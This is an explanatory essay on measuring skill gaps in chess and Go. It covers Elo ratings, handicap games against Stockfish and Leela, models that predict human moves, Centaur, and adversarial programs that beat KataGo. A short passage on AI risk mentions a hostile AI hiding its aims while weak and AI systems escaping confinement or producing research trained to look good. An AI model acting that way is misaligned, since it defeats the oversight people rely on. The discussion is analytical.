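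Hintze's 2022 preprint *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, which has not been peer reviewed, shows how much ratings depend on the intermediate players. He made 420 versions of Stockfish 11 by combining 20 search depths with 21 starting line-ups, 20 of which had pieces missing. Every pair played 18 games. He then simulated ten million more games, deciding each at random according to the earlier results and adjusting the ratings as he went. When any two versions could meet, some ratings rose to 40,000 and others fell below −5,000. When he paired only versions rated within 400 points of each other, the ratings stayed between roughly −2,000 and 5,000.

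The likely reason is saturation. If one version has won all 18 games against another, no finite rating difference fits the record, and every further win raises the winner's rating a little. Versions that are close in strength both score points against each other, so their ratings can settle.

Even the narrower range looked nothing like human ratings. Hintze therefore played the versions with all their pieces against Stockfish set to imitate ratings from 1400 to 2800. He used these matches to rate the versions that searched between 2 and 12 moves deep, then extrapolated along a straight line to rate the deeper ones at the top of his scale.

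Draws also complicate the scale, because each one gives both sides half a point and so pulls the score towards 50%. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 games, of which Stockfish 18 won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398. Its score was 63.8%, which corresponds to a lead of 98 rating points over its opponents. If we leave out the draws, it won more than six games for each loss, which would correspond to a lead of about 320 points.

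Elo is based on points, so 98 is the right figure for it. But strong players draw more. Hintze's deeper-searching versions drew more often than the shallow ones, and against a wider range of opponents. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, an engine close to perfection might gain very few points by removing its last mistakes. Ratings could then bunch together at the top even while engines kept improving.

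### Which gap is larger?

People can agree on every rating and still disagree about which gap is larger. One online dispute concerned a familiar picture of intelligence that puts the village idiot and Einstein close together, with the chimpanzee far below. A critic of the picture argued that the human range is very wide in many fields, and used chess as an example. His opponent supplied the rough ratings: about zero for someone who moves at random, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen. (The zero is a coincidence and could be a couple of hundred points out.)

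| Gap | Rating points | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random mover to median player | 1,000 | 316 to 1 |
| Median player to Carlsen | 1,850 | 42,000 to 1 |
| Carlsen to an engine at 3620 | 770 | 84 to 1 |

The gap between the median player and Carlsen is 1.85 times as large as the gap below the median player when measured in rating points, and 133 times as large when measured in odds, since $10^{4.625}/10^{2.5} = 10^{2.125}$. The critic preferred to measure the gap in odds. He thought of ratings as a logarithmic scale of some underlying ability, so that equal steps in rating meant larger and larger steps in ability. His opponent doubted that any such underlying quantity existed and thought that rating points already measured the gap well.

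His opponent also cited the engine, to show that there is plenty of room above Carlsen, but got the arithmetic wrong. He put its lead at about 600 points and called it about 13 times better than Carlsen. The lead is 770 points, which gives odds of 84 to one, and even 600 points would give 32 to one. The correct figures support his argument better. But the engine's lead over Carlsen is still only about a five-hundredth of Carlsen's lead over the median player when measured in odds, compared with 42% when measured in points.

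I think the way to settle this is to ask what happens when someone draws the players on a line.

 If Ben stands between Anna and Carl, the distance from Anna to Carl has to equal the distance from Anna to Ben plus the distance from Ben to Carl. Odds don't behave like this. Suppose Anna's odds against Ben are 200 to one and Ben's against Carl are two to one. On the Elo model, Anna's odds against Carl are then 400 to one, not 202 to one. Odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

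$$\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$$

Anna's lead of about 920 rating points and Ben's of about 120 add up to 1,040, which corresponds to odds of 400 to one. Any measure that grows with the odds and adds up along a chain of players must be a constant times the logarithm of the odds, so the only choice left is the size of the unit.

Using odds as distances gives strange results. A player as far above the median player as the median player is above the random mover would be rated 2000, and another step of the same size would reach 3000, which is above Carlsen's rating. The gap between the median player and Carlsen is therefore less than twice the gap between the random mover and the median player, but the odds measure makes it 133 times as large. The odds measure is also very sensitive to small rating changes. Carlsen's fall from 2850 to 2804 reduces the ratio in odds from 133 to 102, while the ratio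 in points only falls from 1.85 to 1.80.

None of this proves that 100 points represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. Another possible measure is how long a player needs to find a good new move in a well-known opening, and Carlsen might be at least 100 times faster than the median player. That could be the better measure for someone interested in discoveries, but it compares what two people produce separately, not how they do against each other. The choice of whom to compare also matters, because the figure of 1000 applies to chess players and the median human doesn't play chess.

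### A rating need not be a thing in the head

Another objection to ratings is that a player's ability is too varied for one number to capture. Mr Humman, a small-town player, raises it in Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025). He puts his chances against a visiting International Master, the title below grandmaster, at 40 to 60. A young woman called Tessa tells him that he would need a rating of 2330 to have those odds against a player rated 2400. She offers him a bet at three to one. He turns it down, although he would gain an average of 60 cents per dollar staked if his chance were really 40%.

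Humman says that some players are better at one tactic and some at another, and that there is no little engine in a player's brain with a number on it. Tessa answers that Elo scores depend only on a regularity in the results: if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first usually beats the third.

She also describes a possible explanation for the regularity. In any position, a player has some probability of choosing each legal move. For each position, one can draw an arrow towards whichever of two players is likely to make the better move. If 90% of the arrows point to the same player, that player will usually win, even though the opponent is better in some positions. Humman once lost to a weaker player after a bad night's sleep, but he can have bad nights and still win 75% of their games, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 190 points.

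The story is an argument, not evidence, but it seems right for chess, where practice and talent tend to improve many skills together. Whether the arrows line up as well over a broader range of abilities is a separate, open question. The 10% of arrows that point the other way are the kind of weak spots that can keep even a much stronger player from being instrumentally efficient.

### An amateur against Stockfish

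Stockfish beats every amateur every time from a level start, but removing some of its pieces makes the result uncertain. titotal, whose rating converts to roughly 1100 on the FIDE scale, tried this against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. With all the pieces on the board, the Elo formula predicts that titotal would win one game in 1.3 million. titotal set up the positions on the chess website Lichess and played the site's strongest computer opponent, which searched 22 moves deep and took one second per move.

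| Missing from Stockfish's side | Usual piece value | titotal's results | Rating needed to do as well without odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | Lost 1 game in 10 | About 3930 |
| Two bishops | 6 | Won 2, lost 2 | About 3550 |
| Rook | 5 | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | About 2870 |
| Knight | 3 | Lost every one of a few games | Unknown |

The last column applies the Elo formula to success rates of 90%, 50% and 2%. For rook odds, titotal gives about 2750, but the formula gives about 2870 for a 2% score against a rating of 3549. These ratings are rough because the samples are small and titotal was learning throughout.

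titotal beat Stockfish with an extra queen mainly by trading pieces. By the usual count, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which raised the lead from 30% to 50% and gave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

The extra rook was much less useful than its nominal value suggests. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, so titotal played the opening against Stockfish on roughly level terms. By the time the rook could be used, titotal had usually lost most of the lead. Hintze's engines also lost less from a missing rook than from a missing bishop and pawn, which surprised him because the bishop and pawn add up to only four points. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman argues that the usual values apply to endgames. For the start of the game, he puts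 a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1.

Even with better values, the number of rating points a piece is worth would depend on how strong the players are. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player is about International Master strength. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even when he gave a knight to students rated around 1800, so the knight was worth about 600 points. He thinks an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100 player, and an 1100 player to a 900 player. Between average eight-year-olds, a knight might be worth 50 points, because they lose pieces by accident so often that one extra makes little difference.

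Hintze found almost the reverse. His shallow-searching versions lost more rating points from a missing piece than his deep-searching ones did, perhaps because the deep ones were better at holding a draw. Kaufman's figures are probably the better guide to people, because a shallow search is not much like a child's chess and Hintze warns that no engine plays like a human. The two agree that the value of a piece changes with the strength of the players.

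### Engines that expect mistakes

titotal's easy wins at queen odds owed a lot to the way Stockfish chooses its moves. A conventional engine judges a move by what follows if the opponent replies as well as possible. An engine that starts without its queen is lost against such replies whatever it does, so it looks for the move that loses least. This may be a quiet move that gives a human no trouble at all.

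In an invented example, an engine that is a queen down can play a quiet move or set a trap. With best play, the quiet move leaves it eight pawns' worth behind and the trap leaves it nine behind. The human has a 5% chance of blundering the queen back after the quiet move, and a 40% chance of missing the right reply to the trap and losing the queen. An engine that assumes perfect replies plays the quiet move because it leaves a smaller deficit, while an engine that allows for mistakes sets the trap because it is more likely to win the queen. The first engine has a 23% chance of winning a queen back at least once in five such choices, and the second has a 92% chance.

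Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, has several bots on Lichess that play more like the second engine. According to the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the bots relied for the first year on a setting called contempt, which makes an engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and these were much stronger. By late 2024, all four featured bots used a specialised network, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on Lichess, says with some uncertainty that these networks trained against Maia, a network that imitates human players. A contributor to another thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says the bot plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest one and avoids exchanges,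 which titotal had relied on, unless it has no choice.

Without odds, Leela and Stockfish are about equally strong. On Banks's Fischer random list, Leela has 4080 points and Stockfish 18 has 4093, a difference within the margin of error. But at queen odds, titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, beat Stockfish comfortably, while Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that a human needed close to International Master strength just to break even with Leela in blitz (fast chess). The comparison is rough because titotal faced an older Stockfish and doesn't report playing against the clock. Still, the two human levels differ by more than 1,000 rating points, and much of that difference probably comes from how the engines treat human mistakes. Kaufman estimated in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (lkaufman, 2025) that one new network added about 100 points at the same handicaps, at least against bots that simulate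 humans.

The handicap therefore measures both how well the engine plays chess and how well it predicts its weaker opponent's mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela, which learned from a model of people in general, could predict a particular player better by studying that player's past games. If so, it could give that player more material without getting better at ordinary chess.

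### Leela's results by time and rating

The time limit also changes the handicap. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), gives early results from the beginning of 2024 for the bot that starts without a knight. Lichess ratings are higher than FIDE ratings at this level.

| Time for each player | Games | Leela's estimated Lichess rating | Estimated FIDE rating |
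|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid: at least 5 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | About 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz: from 3 minutes plus 2 seconds to 5 minutes plus 3 seconds | About 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet: 1 minute plus 1 second | About 180 | Above 3400 | None |

In bullet, Leela won 178 games, drew two and lost none against players with an average rating of 2560. This is so close to a perfect score that the estimate can only be a lower limit. More time helps the weaker player, who starts with a winning position and mainly has to avoid mistakes. So for anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in a slow game, there should be a shorter time limit at which the match is even.

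Kaufman's report on Jerusalem covers a much slower event, held on 29 November 2025. The 19 human players each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, handling up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games where it started without a rook, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, so its performance rating (the rating that matches its score) was 2321. No human won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some lost with 90% to 92%.

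Against the titled players, Leela's performance rating rose to 2417. Kaufman explains that Leela plays as if its opponents were strong enough to score 50% at the odds, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Many of the players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, which would mean the figures understate Leela's performance.

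For an even match at this slow pace, Kaufman estimates that the human needs a rating of about:

- 2600 if Leela starts without a knight
- 2400 if it starts without a rook
- 2000 if it starts without two knights

Such figures can't independently place Leela on the human rating scale. If a player rated 2600 breaks even against Leela at knight odds, and a knight is worth 1,000 points, Leela should be rated 3600. But no human has a rating anywhere near that, so an estimate of 1,000 points for a knight must already depend on comparing engine ratings with human ones.

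Kaufman also compares the Jerusalem games with blitz. At rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes plus two seconds a move, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost nine, for a performance rating of 2909. This is about 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. He puts the usual difference between the two speeds at around 500 points, and concludes that the time limit matters more when odds are given. But the blitz opponents were over 500 points stronger, and Leela's performance rating rises with the strength of its opponents, so their strength may explain part of the 600-point difference.

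Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. At first most games were three minutes a side with no extra time, and Leela scored over 86% in 300 games against International Masters and a grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move. In more than 400 games at that speed, only one player finished ahead, Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, who won 20 to 14. Leela performed over 100 rating points worse with the extra second, although by then many of its opponents had practised at the faster speed. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave a winning player over a minute more per game on average.

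*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also covers ordinary Lichess users, grouping games by the human's rating and by handicap, from two missing knights to a missing queen and two rooks. According to the analysis, the figures probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, and people may copy Leela's quick play. A commenter adds that players may resign early because the games don't affect their ratings. One user who played more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in a single rating group. The analysis's estimates of Leela's rating at each handicap, based on these games, seemed a couple of hundred points too high. The Jerusalem event avoided several of these problems but had far fewer games.

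### Handicaps and real conflicts

titotal ran the experiment because of an argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting a highly capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and said there was no point in going into detail because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or Stockfish, with an extra queen. If people caught a rogue AI early, they might have a similar advantage in resources, and at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence would be enough.

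Leela weakens titotal's example, because a player rated 1100 would probably lose to it at queen odds, but it doesn't weaken the principle. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in his life won after about nine failed attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. He thought superhuman search helps much more when there is a lot to search. Once most of the pieces were gone, he could check each of Leela's few possible moves for danger.

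One objection is that these results are not evidence about real conflicts, because chess players see the whole board, know the handicap from the start and cannot build new pieces or persuade the other side's pieces to defect. titotal accepts most of this, and agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. A commenter adds that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so people might never get to fight it while they still had the advantage. But titotal also points out that an AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity.

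Chess can still refute a general rule, even if it cannot predict a war. titotal's games are a counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent side wins whatever the resources, and Leela's games are a counterexample to the opposite claim, that a large material advantage is enough to make up for playing worse. But chess does not provide a fixed exchange rate between material and skill. A queen is worth a different number of rating points against Leela than against Stockfish, so there is little hope of working out what it would be worth in soldiers or power stations.

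An exchange rate would also not settle every argument about keeping AI under control. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* considers a plan to confine AI systems and have them do safety research, and treats odds chess as a tiny analogue of it. The paper mostly agrees with the plan's supporters about whether systems of near-human ability could escape. Its doubts are that people would need too much time to tell good research from research trained to look good, and that developers would make the AI cleverer and give it more tools whenever it failed at the task.

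## Predicting the moves of AlphaZero and of human players

Ratings and handicaps don't show how often a weaker player could predict a stronger one's next move. Vinge's principle implies that the weaker player can't predict every move, but it doesn't rule out predicting most of them. In chess, one group of researchers measured how often grandmasters could find a superhuman program's moves, and others have built programs to predict the moves of ordinary people.

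### Match rate and log loss

The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of positions in which the predictor's first choice is the move the player made. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces a model for predicting human moves, calls this the standard measure for programs that imitate people.

A match rate counts every miss equally, however much the wrong move would have hurt the player's position. Suppose Dora and Emil each try to guess 40 moves that a program made in a game it won. Dora guesses 39 correctly. Her one miss is move 23, where the program moved its king out of danger and she would have taken a pawn, allowing checkmate two moves later. Emil guesses only 30 correctly, but his other ten moves are as good as the program's. Dora's match rate is 97.5% and Emil's is 75%, yet in the program's place she would have lost the game and he would have won it. If every game contains one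 such move and Dora always misses it, she will lose every game while matching 97.5% of the moves.

Log loss uses the probabilities that a predictor gives to the moves, not just its first choice. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the move played in position $i$, then over $N$ positions the log loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor has a log loss of zero, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Suppose two forecasters each expect a rook move in two similar positions. The cautious one gives 60% to the rook move and 30% to a pawn move, while the bold one gives 90% and 1%. The player then moves the rook in one position and the pawn in the other. Both forecasters have a match rate of 50%, but the cautious one's log loss is 0.86 and the bold one's is 2.36. Some papers instead report perplexity, $e^L$, which is 2.4 for the cautious forecaster and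 10.5 for the bold one. Perplexity is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same log loss.

Even a perfect model of a person may have a low match rate. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that a player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position, so the highest possible match rate for amateurs is far below 100%. If someone in a given position moves the rook half the time, the pawn 30% of the time and the knight 20% of the time, nobody can predict more than half of those choices in the long run. A low match rate can therefore come from a player's inconsistency, even when there is no gap in ability.

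### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search explores the moves that might follow. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether top grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess.

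They represented each idea, or concept, as a vector $v$ in the space of numbers with which the network encodes a position. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's encoding of the position $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the encoding at the same point in a worse line. They looked for the vector that solves

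$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t$$

The constraint requires the concept to be more present throughout the preferred line than in the worse one. In practice it needs some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries keeps most entries at zero, so the concept contains little irrelevant information. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

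To find advanced ideas, they searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. They then applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
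- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter relies on how AlphaZero's network encodes human games, so it gives only indirect evidence of what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

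Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions and among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

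| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster a gain of 6 points, apparently by counting 16 puzzles both times.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster narrowly missed AlphaZero's plan by moving a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better only because Black's pawn has moved; otherwise White would be lost. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept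 before training and two of four afterward. In Yudkowsky's terms this is the weak form of uncontainability, because a person who missed the plan can follow it after seeing it.

The overall improvement is encouraging but not strong evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but 0.12 looks too small given their own breakdown. For any set of scores that fits this breakdown and has a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

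The study also describes no control group. The researchers found that an earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A grandmaster who learned only that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles might have improved just as much. The researchers raise this possibility, though they think grandmasters are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept. But the grandmasters had limited time and couldn't play moves against AlphaZero to see its replies, so better teaching might have produced larger gains.

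The scores, including the 25%, are weak evidence of how often grandmasters would match AlphaZero in an ordinary game, because the researchers deliberately looked for positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero chose a different move. They did not test whether the training made anyone a stronger player.

### Engines as predictors of people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used games from Lichess to test whether a much stronger player can easily predict a weaker one's moves. They sorted games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and drew 10,000 from each. After excluding the first five moves by each side and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, they had about 500,000 positions per band.

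They compared versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, versions of Leela from different stages of its training, and their own model, Maia. Maia has a network much like AlphaZero's, but they trained it to predict a person's next move. They trained a separate version for each rating band, each on 12 million games. The table gives each program's highest match rate in any band.

| Program | Highest match rate | Players it matched best |
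|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 move deep | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 moves deep | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version shown | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version shown | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1900 players | 52.9% | 1900 |

Weakening Stockfish does not make it a model of weak players. Every version, including those that Lichess users can beat, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. A shallow search makes different mistakes from people at the same level. The versions searching 11, 13 and 15 moves deep matched human moves at almost the same rate, although their playing strengths were quite different.

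Strength helped to some extent. The strongest Leela predicted people's moves much better than the weakest, and the deepest Stockfish did better than the others. One reason is that people often find good moves, especially when only one move is good and it is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. An engine that always guesses the best move will be right then. But every Maia model predicted moves more accurately than every version of Leela and Stockfish in every rating band from 1100 to 1900. Maia's lowest accuracy in those bands was 46%, as high as Leela's best. It came when the version trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100.

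Search is crucial to AlphaZero's strength, but when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added even a little of it to Maia, Maia's match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence that a stronger program can be worse at predicting human moves. People often choose a move without seeing the refutation that a search would find, so a program that avoids the refuted move will guess wrong. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting bad moves, including large blunders, although every program predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones.

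The study also measured how often the programs chose the same move, which gives a rough idea of how well a weaker player could predict a stronger one in ordinary positions. The 1100 version of Maia matched the strongest Leela's move 57% of the time, and the 1900 version 63%. Both rates are much higher than the grandmasters' 25%, even though the grandmasters are far better players, because most of these positions were not puzzles. Each version of Maia represents the typical choice of a group of players, so a single player would probably match Leela less often.

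These figures also show that match rate is a poor measure of the gap in playing strength. The 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia chose the same move 65% of the time. A player rated 800 points above an opponent is favored by about a hundred to one, though this is only a rough figure because Lichess uses a descendant of the Elo system. That difference decides nearly every game, but it raises agreement with Leela by only six percentage points.

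### Maia's successors

Later models take a player's rating as an input, so one network can imitate players at many levels. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that its model predicted moves better than the original Maia across most levels of move quality, and usually gave a higher probability to the move the person played. That higher probability would improve log loss even where the model's first choice stayed the same. According to *Playing Dumb* (2026), Maia-2 receives the position and both players' rating categories, which run from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and is meant to match play at that level, including the mistakes.

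*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves at present. *Chessformer* describes its training on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels count equally, and a main test on 884,049 positions. Its rating control is very simple. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula, in which the network receives a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong:

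$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

For a rating $k$ of 1200, the mixture is 76% weak and 24% strong, and for 2100 it is 58% weak and 42% strong. Everything else in the network stays the same, so changing the rating changes whose moves the network predicts but not its knowledge of chess.

A model can also learn the habits of one person. *Matilda* cites work that raised the original Maia's match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points by training it on a single player's games. This needed at least 5,000 games per player, and with about 1,000 the original Maia was often better. Maia4All, the system in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, starts from a similar player whom it already models well and can adapt to a new player from about 20 games.

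How well one party predicts another depends heavily on how much of the other's behaviour it has seen. Each version of the original Maia learned from 12 million games, while the grandmasters had 12 to 16 worked puzzles each. It is therefore unfair to treat their scores and Maia's as showing how well the two sides of a single gap predict each other.

### Using a strong engine to model weaker players

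A strong engine can still help predict people's moves if it is combined with a model of how they make mistakes. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has built such a model to detect cheating. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes how an engine first assigns a value to each legal move, and the model then turns these values into probabilities that a player of a given rating will choose each move. The engine's values are the model's only information about chess.

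If $\delta_i$ is how much worse move $i$ is than the best move, and $p_1$ is the probability of the best move, a simplified version of the formula is

$$p_i = p_1^{\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

The parameter $s$ stands for sensitivity, and a player with a lower $s$ responds more to small differences in value. The parameter $c$ stands for consistency in tactical positions, and the full model has a third parameter that brings in the engine's values at shallower search depths. Regan fitted all three to in-person games played from 2010 to 2019 between players of almost equal rating, at levels from 1025 to 2825.

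Take an invented position with three legal moves, set $c$ to 1, and suppose the exponents for a certain player are 1, 2 and 3. The probabilities have to add up to one, so

$$p_1 + p_1^2 + p_1^3 = 1$$

and the player chooses the three moves with probabilities of about 54%, 30% and 16%. For a player whose $s$ is half as large, the exponents become 1, 4 and 9, and the probabilities 71%, 25% and 4%. The best move is the most likely choice for both players, so someone guessing it every time would match the better player more often. This is the pattern that Stockfish's match rates followed. But only the probabilities show how likely the weaker player is to choose the worst move.

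Regan compares a player's record with the model's projections in several ways. One is how often the player chose the engine's first choice. Another also gives credit for moves of equal value, so it would have counted Emil's ten misses as matches. A third averages the value the player lost through inferior moves, with some scaling, so Dora's one missed move would have counted heavily. Agreeing with the engine far more often than the model projects for a player's rating may be evidence of cheating.

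### Centaur

Chess players leave exact records of their moves, and their ratings show which players a model should imitate. Prediction is harder to study where choices are more varied. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature, Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict what people will do in any psychological experiment that can be described in words. They made it by fine-tuning an existing language model on Psych-101, a dataset of over ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments.

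Centaur predicted individual responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. In a test based on four economic games, it predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time, compared with 35% for an artificial agent whose behaviour had matching statistics. Human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern.

Critics object mainly to what Centaur's makers concluded from these results. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts the score of 159 out of 160 and calls the dataset a valuable resource, but disputes the claim that the model contributes to a unified theory of the mind. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that cognitive scientists have also questioned the model's ability to predict human behaviour.

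The original paper partly answers the complaint about theory. In one experiment, it identifies responses that Centaur predicted but a simpler model missed, and uses them to improve the simpler model. The improved model was easy to interpret and predicted responses as well as Centaur did. This is only one case, and in it Centaur helped people find an explanation rather than supplying one itself.

The lack of a theory matters less for measuring a gap, because a correct prediction counts however the predictor arrived at it. Centaur's training on ten million human choices matters more, because its accuracy may come as much from that practice as from any general ability. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that Centaur is more intelligent than the participants whose answers it can predict.

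## Go: a superhuman program with a weakness people can use

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, much as a stronger chess player can start without some pieces. The gap between two Go players is measured by the number of handicap stones that makes their games even.

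The professionals' estimates of their distance from perfect play, which Arbital quotes without naming the speaker, are also in stones. They are guesses, because nobody has ever played a perfect opponent. But they rose from one or two stones to three or four after AlphaGo, which suggests that the best players could not tell how far they were from perfect play.

KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. One user reports that on consumer hardware it can give the world's best players a handicap of three or four stones and still have an even game. KataGo's main developer thinks two stones is closer at tournament speeds, though he could believe three or four for somewhat weaker professionals or for very fast games. Both estimates are based on experience, not on a reported match.

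As with Leela in chess, the handicap also depends on how well the stronger side exploits mistakes. In some of KataGo's training games, one side may search up to eight times as much as the other, and the network gets this difference as input for both sides. The side with more search learns to prefer positions where a shallow search goes wrong, and weaker people tend to go wrong there too. But the same network plays both sides, so it also learns to avoid any trap that works too well. The developer calls this training a minor form of preparation. He believes, without hard data, that strong amateurs and professionals, who lose to KataGo in even games, would do better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players.

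### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Its users count the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo without any search plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman beyond about 128 visits. They trained a second program, the attacker, with the sole aim of beating it:

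1. The attacker started from a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could ask the network about any position but could not read the numbers inside it.
3. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo or to one with more search.

Anyone who can run KataGo can score 50% against it by copying its moves, so the attacker had to do much better than that to show a weakness.

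The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while stray enemy stones were still in its territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer rules in use the territory did not count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way, each time estimating its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its final move. A rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

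Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. The table shows its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the special rule. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
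| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

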